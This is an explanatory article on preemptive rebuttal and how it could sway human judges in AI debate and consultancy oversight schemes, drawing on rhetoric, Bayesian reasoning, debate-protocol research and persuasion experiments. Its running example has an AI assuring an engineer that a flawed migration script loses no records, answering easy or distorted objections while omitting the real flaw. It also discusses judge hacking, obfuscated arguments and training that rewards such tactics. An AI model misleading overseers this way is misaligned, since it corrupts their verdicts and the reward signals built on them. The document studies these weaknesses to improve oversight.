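# Preemptive rebuttal and its effect on human judges of AI arguments

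## What preemptive rebuttal is and why it matters for overseeing AI

Preemptive rebuttal means raising and answering an objection to one's own claim before an opponent or the audience can raise it. A prosecutor does it by telling the jury, "The defence will say the witness had been drinking, but her blood test was clean." A scientist does it by explaining in a paper why a surprising result is not a measurement error. Greek writers on rhetoric called it *prokatalepsis* or *prolepsis*, meaning anticipation, and English handbooks usually spell the first term procatalepsis. It differs from live rebuttal, which answers an objection from a real opponent, in that the speaker chooses the objection and its wording.

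Preemptive rebuttal matters for overseeing AI because AI systems now do work that people cannot easily check. In some proposals, AI systems argue over the answer to a question, and a judge, either a person or another AI model, decides which answer is right. The judge's verdict can also be used to train AI models. A technique that persuades judges whether or not the claim is true would therefore make verdicts less reliable and harm any model trained on them.

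Psychologists have studied two techniques closely related to preemptive rebuttal. Inoculation exposes people to a weakened form of an argument, along with a rebuttal, so that they resist the full argument later. Stealing thunder means disclosing damaging information about one's own side before the opponent does.

### From Greek courts to argumentation theory

*Rhetorica ad Alexandrum*, a Greek handbook from the fourth century BCE, contains an early discussion of preemptive rebuttal. The handbook was credited to Aristotle until the Renaissance, and scholars now attribute it to Anaximenes of Lampsacus, according to the online guide *Rhetoric ad Alexandrum*. It advises the first speaker in a trial to guess what the opponent will say and undermine it in advance, because even forcible arguments "will appear much less weighty to those who have already heard them." The claimed effect on audiences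 doesn't require the opponent's argument to be a bad one. The online guide adds that whoever states the opponent's argument first can also misrepresent it, which is a less respectable benefit.

The handbook also advises the second speaker. If his opponent has already attacked his case, he should ask the court to hear it "from my own lips, not from his", and should call the preemptive attack a strong sign that his opponent has no sound plea.

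Aristotle's *Rhetoric* treats preemptive rebuttal largely as a question of order. Aristotle says the first speaker should normally present his own arguments and then refute his opponent's before the opponent makes them. If the opponent has many different arguments, the first speaker should begin by refuting those, as Callistratus did before the Messenian assembly. The second speaker must first refute the earlier speech, because an audience impressed by one speech will not readily accept an opposing one.

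In his chapter on figures of thought in *Institutio Oratoria*, the Roman teacher Quintilian calls anticipation, or preemptive rebuttal, "of extraordinary value in pleading", but he also saw how it fails. He warns students against raising objections that are easy to meet or assuming that the opponent is a fool. Classroom exercises encourage this habit, which is fatal in court, where "we have to answer our opponent and not ourselves." He tells of the tragedian Accius, whose characters made such apt replies that people asked why he did not become an advocate. Accius answered that his characters said what he wanted them to say, whereas an adversary would probably say what he least wanted.

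An opponent who is present can use a speaker's invented objections against him. Quintilian says the opponent can deny that he meant to say anything so idiotic, or thank the speaker for the kind warning. The strongest retort is that nobody would answer an objection no one had raised unless he knew it to be justified. Quintilian does allow a speaker to answer objections in advance when the other side's case limits what it can argue. If searchers find stolen goods in a man's house, he must say that they came there without his knowledge, or that someone left them with him or gave them to him, so the prosecutor may fairly answer all of these at once.

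In an ordinary dialogue, one party argues, the other objects, and the first replies. Walton (2009), in *Anticipating Objections in Argumentation*, calls an argument proleptic when the first party makes it, anticipates the objection and replies in a single move. Walton's example is a climate scientist named Bruce who doubts that carbon emissions cause climate change and "whose research is not funded by industries that have financial interests at stake". The clause about funding answers a charge of bias that nobody has made yet.

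Walton regards preemptive rebuttal as legitimate, though sometimes associated with fallacies, and sets out a method for using it well. The arguer identifies the type of argument and goes through the standard critical questions for that type. For an appeal to an expert, these include whether the expert is biased and whether other experts agree. The arguer then judges which question would make the most powerful objection in context and includes an answer to it in the argument. Walton concedes that there seems to be no way to anticipate every objection, or even all the most powerful ones. So leaving out an objection does not by itself prove bad faith.

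Other theorists begin with the legitimate purposes of preemptive rebuttal. Johnson (2007), in *Anticipating Objections as a Way of Coping With Dissensus*, starts from argumentation as an attempt at rational persuasion. *Addressing Anticipated Countermoves As A Form Of Strategic Manoeuvring* (2006) treats the move as both a critical test of the arguer's position and a way to give that position the strongest possible defence. A judge would like to reward the testing but sees only the defence.

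### A migration script that loses no records

Suppose a company is moving its order history from an old database to a new one. An AI system has written a script to copy the records and assures the engineer in charge that none will be lost. The engineer has to decide whether to run the script but doesn't have time to check every line.

The script has a flaw that can make it skip records. It copies them in batches of 1,000, oldest change first, and each new batch starts with records that changed later than the last one copied. If records 1,000 and 1,001 changed in the same second, the first batch ends with record 1,000, the next starts with later changes, and the script never copies record 1,001.

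The AI's message lists three objections and answers each. The connection might drop halfway, but the script saves its place and resumes. Accented letters might come out garbled, but the script converts them, as a test run shows. The new database might reject long entries, but the script widens the columns first. All three answers are correct, but the message does not mention shared timestamps.

That is one of four things a preemptive rebuttal can be, and from the engineer's chair they look much alike.

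- A sound answer to the strongest objection. Here the AI has written a better script. It raises the problem of shared timestamps itself and points to the line that sorts records by time and then by a unique record number, which removes the problem. The claim is true, and the engineer can confirm it in a minute.
- A weak answer. The AI raises shared timestamps and replies that the script counts the records it reads and the records it writes, and that the two counts match. They will always match, since the script never reads a record that it skips.
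- An answer to a distorted objection. The AI writes that two records with the same timestamp might overwrite each other, and replies, correctly, that each has its own record number. An engineer with a half-formed worry about timestamps crosses it off.
- A long list that hides an omission. This is the original message, with three objections or with fifteen, all of them fair and all well answered.

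The engineer can catch the weak answer just by thinking carefully about the reply, because everything needed is on the page. To catch the distortion, the engineer has to know the real objection. The omission is harder to catch, because no sentence in the message is false and the engineer has to think of what the message leaves out. A long list may also make that seem unnecessary, though whether it does is a question for experiments.

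### How debate and consultancy work

Debate is the best-known proposal for getting a missing objection in front of the judge. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, set it out as a game:

1. Two AI agents see the same question.
2. Each states an answer.
3. They take turns making short statements, up to a limit.
4. A human judge reads the exchange and decides which agent wins.
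5. Each agent tries to maximise its chance of winning, and one agent's win is the other's loss.

The judge follows a simple instruction, such as to pick the agent who said the most useful true thing. The proposal depends on the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie.

Their example is a question about where to go on vacation. Alice says Alaska, Bob says Bali, and Alice objects that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time for Bali. Bob replies that expedited service takes only two weeks. A preemptive Bob would open by saying that the traveller should go to Bali and that the passport is no obstacle, because expedited service takes only two weeks. This opening combines Walton's three moves. Alice can no longer be the first to raise the passport problem, in her own words, but she still has a turn to respond and can point out if the expedited service has a month's backlog.

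Irving and colleagues also describe debate in the notation of complexity theory, which shows what a preemptive rebuttal leaves out. Let H be the judge's yes or no. A single agent answering question q succeeds if ∃x H(q, x), that is, if there is some message x that the judge accepts. With an opponent, the condition becomes ∃x ∀y H(q, x, y), so the judge must still accept x after every possible reply y. A speaker who supplies the objections chooses both x and y. The condition is then only ∃x ∃y H(q, x, y), which again requires only some message that the judge accepts. However many objections the speaker adds, ∃y becomes ∀y only if someone who wants the claim to fail chooses the reply.

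In consultancy, the model arguing to the judge has no opponent. In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024), the judge questions a single "consultant" model that argues for one of two options. Researchers normally assign the consultant the wrong option half the time. When the consultant chooses its own side, this is called open consultancy. The judge's questions partly substitute for an opponent, but they only cover problems the judge has thought of. In some versions, such as the one in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), the judge reads the consultant's speeches but cannot interact with the consultant.

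Researchers mostly use consultancy as a baseline for debate, and it is probably easy to beat because the consultant is wrong so often. *Confirmation bias* (2025) notes that such baselines can induce automation bias, the tendency to defer to a machine's answer. Yet consultancy is much closer than debate to how people use AI now. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that a person deciding whether to accept one model's answer is in a consultancy. The engineer with the migration script is an example. The same paper cites a 2023 experiment with human judges in which many of the errors under consultancy arose because the consultant obscured the relevant evidence, much like the long list that leaves something out.

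### How a verdict becomes a reward

Oversight of this kind is often meant for training models as well as for deciding single questions. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) describes the training process. Two systems debate a question, a human judges the debate, and the verdict determines their rewards. Reinforcement learning then makes the model more likely to produce the kinds of text that won, and the cycle repeats many times. Ordinary training on human feedback works similarly but without an opponent, which is why the 2024 self-play study describes single consultancy as a simplified version of it.

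Judging every debate would take a lot of human time, so Irving and colleagues suggest training another model to predict the human verdict and letting it judge most debates. A good enough predictor will presumably also predict the judges' mistakes. Irving and colleagues note that nobody needs to run the debate after training. The debating model answers directly, and it keeps whatever habits the verdicts rewarded.

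The judge's decisions are the only part of this loop that can favor true answers over false ones. Buhl and colleagues therefore list "good human input" among the key assumptions of their argument, meaning that human judgments reward correct answers reliably enough over the questions people judge. A technique that sways judges whether or not a claim is true threatens that assumption.

Training gives a model an incentive to use preemptive rebuttal. The technique takes only a few sentences and requires no new facts. A judge with an unanswered worry tends to vote no, so a message that settles the worry earns more reward, and the reward is the same whether the answer is sound or only looks sound. Training also affects which objections the model raises. If the script is bad, messages that mention the shared timestamps will lose more often than messages that leave them out, so training favours leaving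 them out. This can happen without any intention to deceive, as long as the model sometimes produces both kinds of message and receives more reward for one of them.

Researchers call the general problem judge hacking, which means winning by exploiting a judge's predictable errors instead of by being right. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) cites training runs in which debaters became more accurate on mathematical reasoning but also learned to hack the judge. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) reports better results for debate than for training without it, but describes judge hacking as "probably the default result" of debate training unless something restricts the debaters. The debates in that study had word limits of up to 150 words, which leaves little room for fifteen objections and fifteen answers. Preemptive rebuttal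 is a plausible form of judge hacking, but the reasoning above does not show that any model has hacked a judge this way.

Preemptive rebuttal also differs from an obfuscated argument, which is a false argument whose flaw neither debater can feasibly find. Anyone who looks in the right place can easily find the flaw in the migration script.

### Technique effect and discrimination

The technique effect is the change in the share of judges who choose a side when that side uses the technique, whether or not the side is right. Discrimination is how much more often judges accept true claims than false ones. A technique can have a large effect on verdicts without changing discrimination.

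Suppose judges pick the right side of a debate 60% of the time, and preemptive rebuttal raises the win rate of whichever side uses it by 10 percentage points.

| Who uses preemptive rebuttal | Judges who pick the right side |
|---|---|
| Neither side | 60% |
| The right side only | 70% |
| The wrong side only | 50% |
| Both sides | 60% |

Suppose a debater argues the correct side half the time. If neither side uses preemptive rebuttal, it wins 50% of its debates. If only it uses the technique, it wins 70% when right and 50% when wrong, for an average of 60%. If only its opponent does, its average drops to 40%. Using the technique raises a debater's win rate by 10 points whatever the opponent does, so training should push both to use it. Accuracy then returns to 60%, and neither debater wins more often than before. A researcher who compared accuracy before and after would see no change.

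In consultancy, no opponent can cancel the effect. Suppose judges accept 60% of true claims and 40% of false ones, a discrimination of 20 points. With preemptive rebuttal, they accept 70% and 50%. They accept more claims, but they are no better at telling true ones from false ones, because discrimination is still 20 points. If half the claims are true, accuracy also stays at 60%, so the usual experimental design, in which the consultant is wrong half the time, hides the change. Accuracy falls to 54% if only one claim in five is true and rises to 66% if four in five are, even though judges accept more of the false claims than before in both cases.

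The flat 10 points is an assumption and may well be wrong. Anticipating objections is a mark of careful reasoning. Quintilian thought a teacher should praise a pupil as much for thinking out the other side's arguments as for finding his own. Someone who has searched for ways a script could lose records is more likely to have written one that loses none, and sound answers to objections should be easier to produce for true claims than for false ones. If the technique raised judges' acceptance of true claims in the consultancy by 15 points and of false ones by 5, to 75% and 45%, discrimination would rise to 30 points. If it raised acceptance of true claims by 5 points and of false ones by 15, perhaps because false claims raise more doubts that need answering, the rates would be 65% and 55%, and discrimination would fall to 10 points.

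Which of these holds probably depends on what the judge can check. An engineer who can compare the two databases record by record will quickly separate the sound answer from the other three cases, but one who can only read the message has four well-organised lists of objections and answers and can't check which one is true.

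## What theory says a judge should conclude

An engineer who can only read the message can still ask how often messages like it accompany bad scripts. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief based on evidence, turns the answer into a degree of confidence. The engineer starts with the odds that the claim is true, which are the chance that it is true divided by the chance that it is false. The engineer then multiplies those odds by the likelihood ratio, which is how often the evidence appears with true claims divided by how often it appears with false ones.

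Suppose the script is as likely to be good as bad, and the AI system produces convincing preemptive answers for 90% of true claims and 80% of false ones. These figures are illustrative, though a high rate for false claims seems reasonable for a fluent system that picks its own objections. The likelihood ratio is 0.9 / 0.8 = 1.125, so three well-answered objections should raise the engineer's belief that the script is good only from 50% to 1.125 / 2.125, or about 53%.

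If the engineer instead thinks that only 30% of false claims come with convincing answers, the ratio becomes 0.9 / 0.3 = 3, and belief goes to 75%. That 30% might be about right for human colleagues, who would struggle to defend a botched script convincingly. The message is the same, and the extra 22 points come entirely from overestimating how hard it is to sound thorough.

The average belief of a judge with the right figures cannot rise. Convincing answers are missing for 10% of true claims and 20% of false ones. When they are missing, that judge's belief in the claim falls to 33%, and the average over all messages stays at 50%. The mistaken judge's belief averages 66%, although only half the claims are true.

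How much harm the judge's mistake does depends on the decision. If both judges accept any claim they think more likely true than false, both accept 90% of true claims and 80% of false ones, so discrimination is 10 points for each. But an engineer should want better than even odds before running a script that copies a company's order history. If the engineer requires a 70% chance that the script is good, the well-informed judge turns every script down and asks for a test, while the mistaken judge runs 90% of the good scripts and 80% of the bad ones.

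### Adding a critic

Suppose a critic now attacks each claim. It finds a convincing objection to 20% of true claims, since judges sometimes accept bad objections, and to 70% of false ones. It fails on the other 80% of true claims and 30% of false ones, so its failure has a likelihood ratio of 0.8 / 0.3, or about 2.67. Multiplying by the earlier 1.125 gives 3, and the judge's belief in the claim rises to 75%. Most of that rise comes from the critic's failure and very little from the preemptive answers.

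Multiplying the two ratios requires independence, meaning that among true claims, and separately among false ones, the critic is just as likely to land an objection whether or not the speaker has already given convincing answers. Speakers use preemptive rebuttal to make objections less likely to land, which violates this assumption. Suppose that after such answers the critic lands an objection against only 40% of false claims. The critic's failure then has a ratio of 0.8 / 0.6, and the combined ratio is 1.5. The judge should therefore be 60% confident that the claim is true, but a judge who doesn't know about the drop will stay at 75%.

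| What the judge has seen | Combined likelihood ratio | Correct belief |
|---|---|---|
| Convincing preemptive answers, no critic | 1.125 | 53% |
| The same answers, and a critic at full strength lands nothing | 3 | 75% |
| The same answers, and a critic weakened by them lands nothing | 1.5 | 60% |

Preemption might also blunt bad objections to true claims, which would help the judge. If it cut their success rate from 20% to 10%, the correct belief would be 63%, still well short of 75%. A convincing objection can also become weaker evidence. With the critic at full strength, it should lower belief to 24%. If the critic's success against false claims is cut to 40% and its success against true ones is unchanged, it should lower belief only to 36%, because a larger share of convincing objections are bad ones.

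The critic's success rate against false claims is therefore the number to watch. A judge can use probability theory to decide what to conclude from that rate, but not to determine whether preemptive rebuttal lowers it.

### Why a lie should be hard to defend

Irving and colleagues' case for debate amounts to a claim that this success rate will be high. They give examples and treat whether the claim holds in a given setting as an empirical question. In one game, two debaters see a photograph that the judge cannot see, and each may reveal a single pixel. Alice says, truthfully, that it shows a cat, and that the centre of a small rectangle is the cat's green eye. Bob has to argue that it shows a dog, so he can't concede the eye and says it is a blade of grass. Alice replies that grass would leave green at the top or bottom of the rectangle. Each new lie has to fit the photograph, and Alice needs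 to find only one place where it doesn't. Irving and colleagues played the game informally and found lying extremely difficult.

The advantage depends partly on making the liar stick to one answer. In another of their games, AI agents reveal pixels of a handwritten digit to an image classifier, which acts as the judge. From six random pixels, the classifier identifies the digit correctly 59.4% of the time. Debate raises that to 88.9% if the liar must commit to one wrong digit at the start, but only to 74.4% if any wrong guess by the classifier counts as a win for the liar.

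One advantage of preemptive rebuttal is that it commits the speaker to a written answer. If the migration AI states that its counts of records read and written prove that none are missing, it can't easily claim later that it meant some other check, and a critic can quote the answer back.

Irving and colleagues add a rule that a debater can win by exposing a flaw in just one of the opponent's arguments, however many the opponent has made. In competitive debate, by contrast, debaters lose credit for leaving any argument unanswered. The rule keeps AI debates short. The full case for an answer is a branching tree of points and counterpoints, far too large to read, and a debate follows one path through it as each side steers towards the other's weakest point. If the critic had to answer everything, a speaker could win by adding more arguments.

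Under the one-flaw rule, an exhaustive list should be a poor strategy, because each added answer gives the critic another chance to find a mistake. If each answer has a 5% chance of containing a mistake that the critic can expose, the chance that none of fifteen answers contains one is 0.95¹⁵, or 46%. For three answers, it is 86%. A speaker who expects the judge to apply the rule should give only the few answers it is surest of.

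A list that hides an omission is harder to challenge, since all fifteen answers may be correct. Barnes and Christiano reported a version of this problem in *Debate update* (2020), from experiments with human debaters. A dishonest debater could make claims that were each correct but misleading together, and the honest debater, who had to dispute one of them, couldn't challenge what they implied together. Their remedy was to let debaters also argue over which answer was better, given everything said in the round. The critic of the migration script could then accept all fifteen answers and say that they leave out shared timestamps.

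The rule is hard to follow because the judge has to disregard fourteen good answers if the fifteenth is bad. Irving and colleagues expect judges to have trouble with this. If Bob makes one emotionally convincing point and one weaker one, and Alice shows that the weaker one is misleading, the judge may still believe the emotionally convincing one. The researchers suggest explicit instructions. For arguments that combine many pieces of weak evidence, they suggest having debaters state their confidence in each piece, so that a critic can attack a weak point only if the debater overstated it.

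Taken literally, the one-flaw rule also conflicts with Bayes' rule. Suppose the AI wrongly explains how its script converts accented letters but handles timestamps properly. The script still copies every record, so an engineer deciding whether to run it should mostly ignore the mistake. A judge who forms beliefs by the one-flaw rule discards evidence, though the rule makes sense for assigning rewards in training, because a debater that loses over any flaw learns to leave flaws out.

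### Advocates who can hide facts but not invent them

Economists asked a similar question before anyone proposed AI debate. In *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties* (1986), Paul Milgrom and John Roberts model a decision-maker who depends on information from people with a stake in the outcome. These people can withhold facts, but they can't successfully lie, because the decision-maker can verify whatever they report.

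A judge can sometimes learn the truth from a single interested party. If a buyer knows which features of a product matter and knows that the seller wants a sale, the buyer can assume the worst about anything the seller leaves out. The seller with the best product then gains by proving its quality. So does the seller with the second best, whose product would otherwise seem worse than it is, and so on down to the worst seller, who has nothing to gain by speaking. Similarly, an engineer who knows that shared timestamps can break a batch copy can assume the worst if the AI's message doesn't mention them.

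An engineer who has never thought of timestamps can't do this. Milgrom and Roberts find that competition between interested parties can't in general make up for such ignorance, but that it can if their interests are sufficiently opposed. This requires that whenever the decision-maker is about to choose wrongly, someone who would gain from a correction has the proof. Then even a decision-maker who takes every report at face value ends up choosing correctly.

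A debate with one winner and one loser supplies the opposed interests but not the proof. The critic still has to know about the timestamps, and the engineer has to recognise the evidence on seeing it. If both conditions hold, preemptive rebuttal does no harm in this model, because a fact has the same force whoever reports it, in whatever order or words. Any harm found in experiments must come from judges or critics who don't behave as they do in the model.

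In *Debates and Decisions* (2001), Jacob Glazer and Ariel Rubinstein model a debate in which the judge has time for only two arguments in total. A question has five aspects, each equally likely to favour either side, and the right decision is the one that at least three aspects favour. Both debaters know all five, but each can cite only aspects that actually favour their own side. There are 32 equally likely combinations, and the problem is to find the rule that leads the judge to the wrong decision in the fewest of them.

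The best rule gets 4 combinations wrong if one debater makes both arguments, but only 3 if one debater makes an argument and the other replies. Under one rule that gets only 3 wrong, the first debater wins unless the second gives a reply that counts.

| First debater cites | Replies that count |
|---|---|
| Aspect 1 | Aspect 2 |
| Aspect 2 | Aspect 3 or 5 |
| Aspect 3 | Aspect 4 |
| Aspect 4 | Aspect 2 or 5 |
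| Aspect 5 | Aspect 1 or 4 |

Under this rule, aspect 3 is a good reply to aspect 2 but not the reverse, even though all five aspects matter equally. The asymmetry works because the judge also learns from the arguments the second debater could not make. For example, a debater who answers aspect 3 with aspect 2 presumably could not argue from aspect 4.

A preemptive rebuttal invalidates that inference. Suppose the first debater truthfully says, "Aspect 3 is on my side. My opponent will bring up aspect 2, but that is no answer." If the judge applies the same rule without asking who chose the reply, the first debater can win with a single favourable aspect out of five. The rule then gets 15 of the 32 combinations wrong, only one fewer than always siding with the first debater. A reply is informative here only if an opponent chose it, which is the difference between ∃y and ∀y in the notation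 of Irving and colleagues.

### Flaws that nobody can find

Everything so far assumes that the critic can find the flaw. Barnes and Christiano's main finding was that a dishonest debater can often build an obfuscated argument, whose flaw neither side can find. Their simplest illustration is a debate over whether RSA-2048, a 617-digit number designed to be infeasible to factor, has any factors besides 1 and itself. An honest debater can show that it does, using a quick test that detects composite numbers without factoring them. The dishonest debater picks a number X and claims that there are no such factors below X and none above it. One of these claims must be false, but an honest debater who could always tell which one would be able to factor the number.

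Barnes and Christiano doubt that this particular trick would fool a judge, who might notice that one argument is much easier to check than the other. They also give a general recipe, which they found they could apply to all the physics questions they were studying:

1. Start with the answer to defend, which may be false.
2. Find a relevant subclaim that is probably true if the answer is right, and about 50% likely to be true if it is wrong.
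3. Argue that the subclaim is true and supports the answer.
4. Defend the subclaim in the same way, and repeat.

After many rounds, the debater is either defending something true or has collected enough false assumptions to support almost anything. The judge sees a long argument that one debater says is sound and the other says must contain a mistake. If one step in a thousand is wrong, checking ten at random finds it 1% of the time, so the flawed argument looks nearly the same to the judge as a sound one. Buhl and colleagues note that this lets a dishonest debater force a draw in ordinary debate protocols.

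Fifteen answers that each rest on a chain of technical steps could be like this, unlike three short answers about a migration script. The one-flaw rule would then protect the speaker, because a critic who can say only that something is wrong has not exposed a flaw.

One response is to make the speaker write out the complete argument in steps that a person could judge. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier protocol, called doubly-efficient debate, that works this way. For a change to a piece of software, the speaker would have to explain every part of the code so fully that the documentation already answers any plausible criticism. This makes preemptive rebuttal compulsory and complete. In theory that is acceptable, because the speaker no longer chooses which objections to answer and the opponent can point to any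 faulty step, but it makes the argument long.

Prover-estimator debate tries to avoid that cost. A simplified version goes like this:

1. The prover states an answer and breaks the case for it into subclaims.
2. The estimator gives each subclaim a probability of being true.
3. The prover picks a subclaim and says whether the estimator's figure is too high, too low or about right.
4. The prover breaks that subclaim down in turn, and the process continues until a person can judge what is left.
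5. The prover earns reward for correctly identifying the estimator's errors, and the estimator loses the same amount. The prover also earns a starting reward, which tends to be larger if the estimator's first estimate agrees with the prover's answer.

The estimator doesn't need to find the flaw. Suppose one of ten subclaims is false and neither side knows which. The estimator gives each a 10% chance of being false. The prover can do no better than choose a subclaim at random, and it will usually choose a true one, for which the estimate is off by only 10 percentage points. If the prover obfuscates again in the next round, the error is about one point, so the prover gains almost nothing by obfuscating.

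Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that a dishonest prover cannot profit on average against a suitable estimator, which needs only moderately more computing power than the prover. They also prove that an honest prover can win against any estimator if it can answer every subclaim and its argument is stable, meaning that small doubts about the parts cause only small doubts about the whole. Formally, an argument is ρ-stable if, whenever each subclaim's answer has at most a probability ε of being wrong, the conclusion changes with probability at most ρε. With d levels of subclaims, the honest prover's guaranteed reward is 1/ρ^(d+1), so it shrinks quickly as ρ grows. The July 2026 version of the paper corrects an error in the main theorem caused by an earlier definition of stability.

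Their example of a stable argument is a scientific literature in which two-thirds of studies find that a drug works. The majority disappears only if a quarter of the favourable studies, or a sixth of all the studies, are flawed. A 25% chance of error in each favourable study can therefore be enough to make it certain that the conclusion is overturned, so ρ is 4.

A long preemptive list does much worse. If fifteen answers must all be right for the claim to hold, a 1% chance of error in each can add up to a 15% chance that the claim fails, so ρ is 15. With a single level of subclaims, the honest prover's guaranteed reward is 1/225. A suspicious estimator can beat a correct argument of this kind by doubting every answer slightly. Brown-Cohen and colleagues accept this because the protocol can't separate correct fragile arguments from incorrect ones, and rejecting both is safer than accepting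 both. An honest AI would do better to offer evidence that doesn't depend on every answer being right, such as a record-by-record comparison of the two databases.

The protocol doesn't solve the problem of omission, though. The theorem assumes a procedure that correctly decides whether the answers to a set of subclaims establish the main claim. For the migration script, that procedure would have to account for ways to lose a record other than dropped connections, accented letters and long entries, and the engineer doesn't know that any exist. It is also unclear whether models can learn the game in practice. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) saw no clear learning in tests with small models, though they don't think this refutes the theory.

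### Judges who make predictable mistakes

A judge's random errors are manageable, because asking more judges or asking again averages them out. Predictable errors are worse. Irving's 2025 post *dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* assumes that human judges are wrong on at most a small fraction ε of questions, but that nobody knows which ones.

Alice argues that a statement is true and Bob, the critic, argues against her. The post proposes also letting Bob overwrite the judge's answers to questions he chooses, up to a fraction ε of all questions. If both players have unlimited computing power, Alice wins only if she has an argument that survives whatever Bob overwrites. An argument that depends on all fifteen of its answers fails if Bob overwrites any one of them, while an argument with several independent supports is more likely to survive.

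The weak point is the phrase "of all questions". A judge might be wrong on only 1% of the questions people normally ask. But debaters choose what the judge has to decide, and training could lead them to choose questions almost entirely from that 1%. The judge's error rate on ordinary questions would then be a poor guide to their error rate in debates. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) makes a similar point about AI-generated safety research, where optimisation concentrates mistakes where human reviewers are least likely to catch them.

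Preemptive rebuttal gives an AI an easy way to choose the judge's questions. By answering an objection about records overwriting each other, the AI moves the engineer from a question about skipped records to one about record numbers. The engineer might get the first question wrong or might pursue it, but will get the second right. The engineer then wrongly concludes that timestamps are not a problem, even though each individual judgment was correct.

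Readers of Irving's post objected that nobody can measure ε on questions with no known answers. Suggestions in the replies were to check judges against larger teams with more time and expertise, or to raise ε until the system stops making useful progress and then lower it a little. Another objection was that Bob could use his whole allowance on the one topic under dispute, which might be a tiny fraction of all questions, and so defeat true claims as well as false ones.

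The cognitive scientist Konstantinos Voudouris has led work that applies psychology to the same problem. *AI alignment is a human problem*, by Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues, names five bottlenecks in human supervision, among them biased and context-sensitive judgment, limited attention, and the difficulty of verifying work that exceeds the judge's expertise. A separate 2026 paper by a team under Voudouris deals with judge hacking. According to *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, that paper shows that systematic judge errors could let dishonest debaters win. It also stresses judges' worst-case performance, on the claims an adversary could steer them towards, and argues that diverse juries might reduce the risk.

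Diversity matters because a jury helps only if a trick that works on one member tends to fail on the others. If five judges are each right 60% of the time and err independently, their majority is right 68% of the time. If a technique lowers each judge's accuracy to 40%, the majority is right only 32% of the time, and a bigger jury would do even worse. Early tests are consistent with this, since deliberation helped panels of varied AI judges but not panels of identical ones.

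Judges do seem to make errors that debaters can exploit. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) report an experiment with 369 people in which rhetorical manipulations such as jargon and padding moved verdicts 8.6 points towards whichever side used them. AI critics can also learn to exploit such errors during training. In preliminary runs for *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, critics with no length limit soon dominated by exploiting the judge's preference for long answers.

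### Which assumptions preemptive rebuttal breaks

A critic that knows about shared timestamps and has a turn to speak can state the real problem with the flawed migration script, whether the AI gave the weak answer, answered the distorted objection or left timestamps out. In theory, the judge then rejects the script every time.

Preemptive rebuttal can save it only if some part of that story fails. The critic's knowledge probably won't, since reading the AI's answers doesn't make the critic forget about timestamps. The critic is more likely to run out of room. A critic who feels bound to address fifteen answers in 150 words may never reach the sixteenth point, although the one-flaw rule removes that obligation if the judge applies it.

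The judge has to give the critic's objection the weight it would have had if nobody had mentioned timestamps before. This is hardest when the AI has already rebutted a distorted version of the objection, because the engineer has dismissed timestamps as a concern and the critic now seems to be repeating a point that the AI has answered. The critic can plainly see how the two objections differ, but someone who doesn't know databases sees only a small difference in wording.

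To interpret a critic's failure correctly, the judge also has to know how often the critic catches false claims. A critic might normally catch 70% of them but only 40% after a good preemptive rebuttal, and a judge can learn these rates only from cases where the right answer eventually comes out.

In consultancy, the judge's only remaining protection is to treat silence as an admission, as the sceptical buyer does. This works for objections the judge can already name. With a critic, the outcome depends largely on whether an objection carries less weight when the judge hears it first from the side it counts against. The Greek handbook says it does, even when the objection is strong. Neither Bayes' rule nor the economists' models give a reason for this, so the handbook's claim is about human psychology.

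## Experiments comparing one-sided and two-sided messages

Since the Second World War, psychologists have tested claims like the handbook's by writing two messages that argue for the same conclusion and comparing how well each persuades. A one-sided message gives only the case for its conclusion, while a two-sided message also states opposing arguments. Psychologists call a two-sided message refutational if it answers those arguments and non-refutational if it does not. A speaker who uses preemptive rebuttal produces a refutational two-sided message.

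Nearly all of these experiments measure how far people move towards a conclusion, without varying whether the conclusion is true. Researchers can use them to estimate the technique effect but can learn little from them about discrimination.

### Soldiers and the war with Japan

The best-known early experiment comes from Carl Hovland, Arthur Lumsdaine and Fred Sheffield's research at the US War Department, published in *Experiments on Mass Communication* (1949). It tested what changed soldiers' opinions about how long Japan would fight on after Germany surrendered. Cohen (1964) describes the design in *The Communication*. One group of 214 soldiers heard a fifteen-minute talk that used facts about Japan's strength to argue that the war would be long. Another 214 heard the same material with four more minutes, spread through the talk, on American advantages and Japanese weaknesses. A control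 group of 197 heard neither talk. All the soldiers gave their opinions before and after.

Both talks changed opinions a great deal, and neither was more effective across the whole audience. The two-sided talk worked better on men who had expected a short war, and the one-sided talk on men who already expected a long one. The two-sided talk also worked better on more educated men, whatever they had believed before, while the one-sided talk worked best on less educated men who already agreed with it.

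Japan surrendered about three months after Germany, so both talks had moved soldiers towards a false conclusion. The four extra minutes contained facts that pointed to the right answer, but they made the talk no less persuasive overall. The experiment had no matching talk for a true conclusion, so it can't show whether the soldiers would have believed a true one more readily. But people can evidently move towards a false claim even when the speaker making it also gives them facts against it.

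Cohen also describes a 1955 study by Donald Thistlethwaite and Joseph Kamenetsky, in which mentioning opposing facts reduced opinion change when the audience didn't already know them. Leaving out well-known opposing facts also weakened the appeal. A persuader who cares only about winning should therefore raise the objections the audience already has in mind and omit the rest. The flawed migration script's message follows this pattern. It addresses dropped connections and garbled letters, which most engineers would think of, but omits the possibility of two records changing in the same second, which few would consider.

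### The average effect

The wartime researchers did not vary how fully the talk answered the opposing facts, which later studies found to affect persuasion. *Meta-analysis comparing the persuasiveness of one-sided and two-sided messages* (Allen, 1991) combined the results of earlier experiments. It found that two-sided messages that refuted the opposing arguments persuaded more than one-sided messages, which in turn persuaded more than two-sided messages that mentioned the opposing arguments without refuting them. *Testing a model of message sidedness* (Allen, Hale and colleagues, 1990) had found the same order in an experiment with 17 messages.

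Allen also tested two explanations. The first was that the best type of message depends on whether the audience already agrees, as it had for the soldiers. The second, the discounting hypothesis, was that people give less weight to a speaker who seems to be hiding the other side. The combined results fitted only the discounting hypothesis, so the effect of prior opinion found among the soldiers may not be general.

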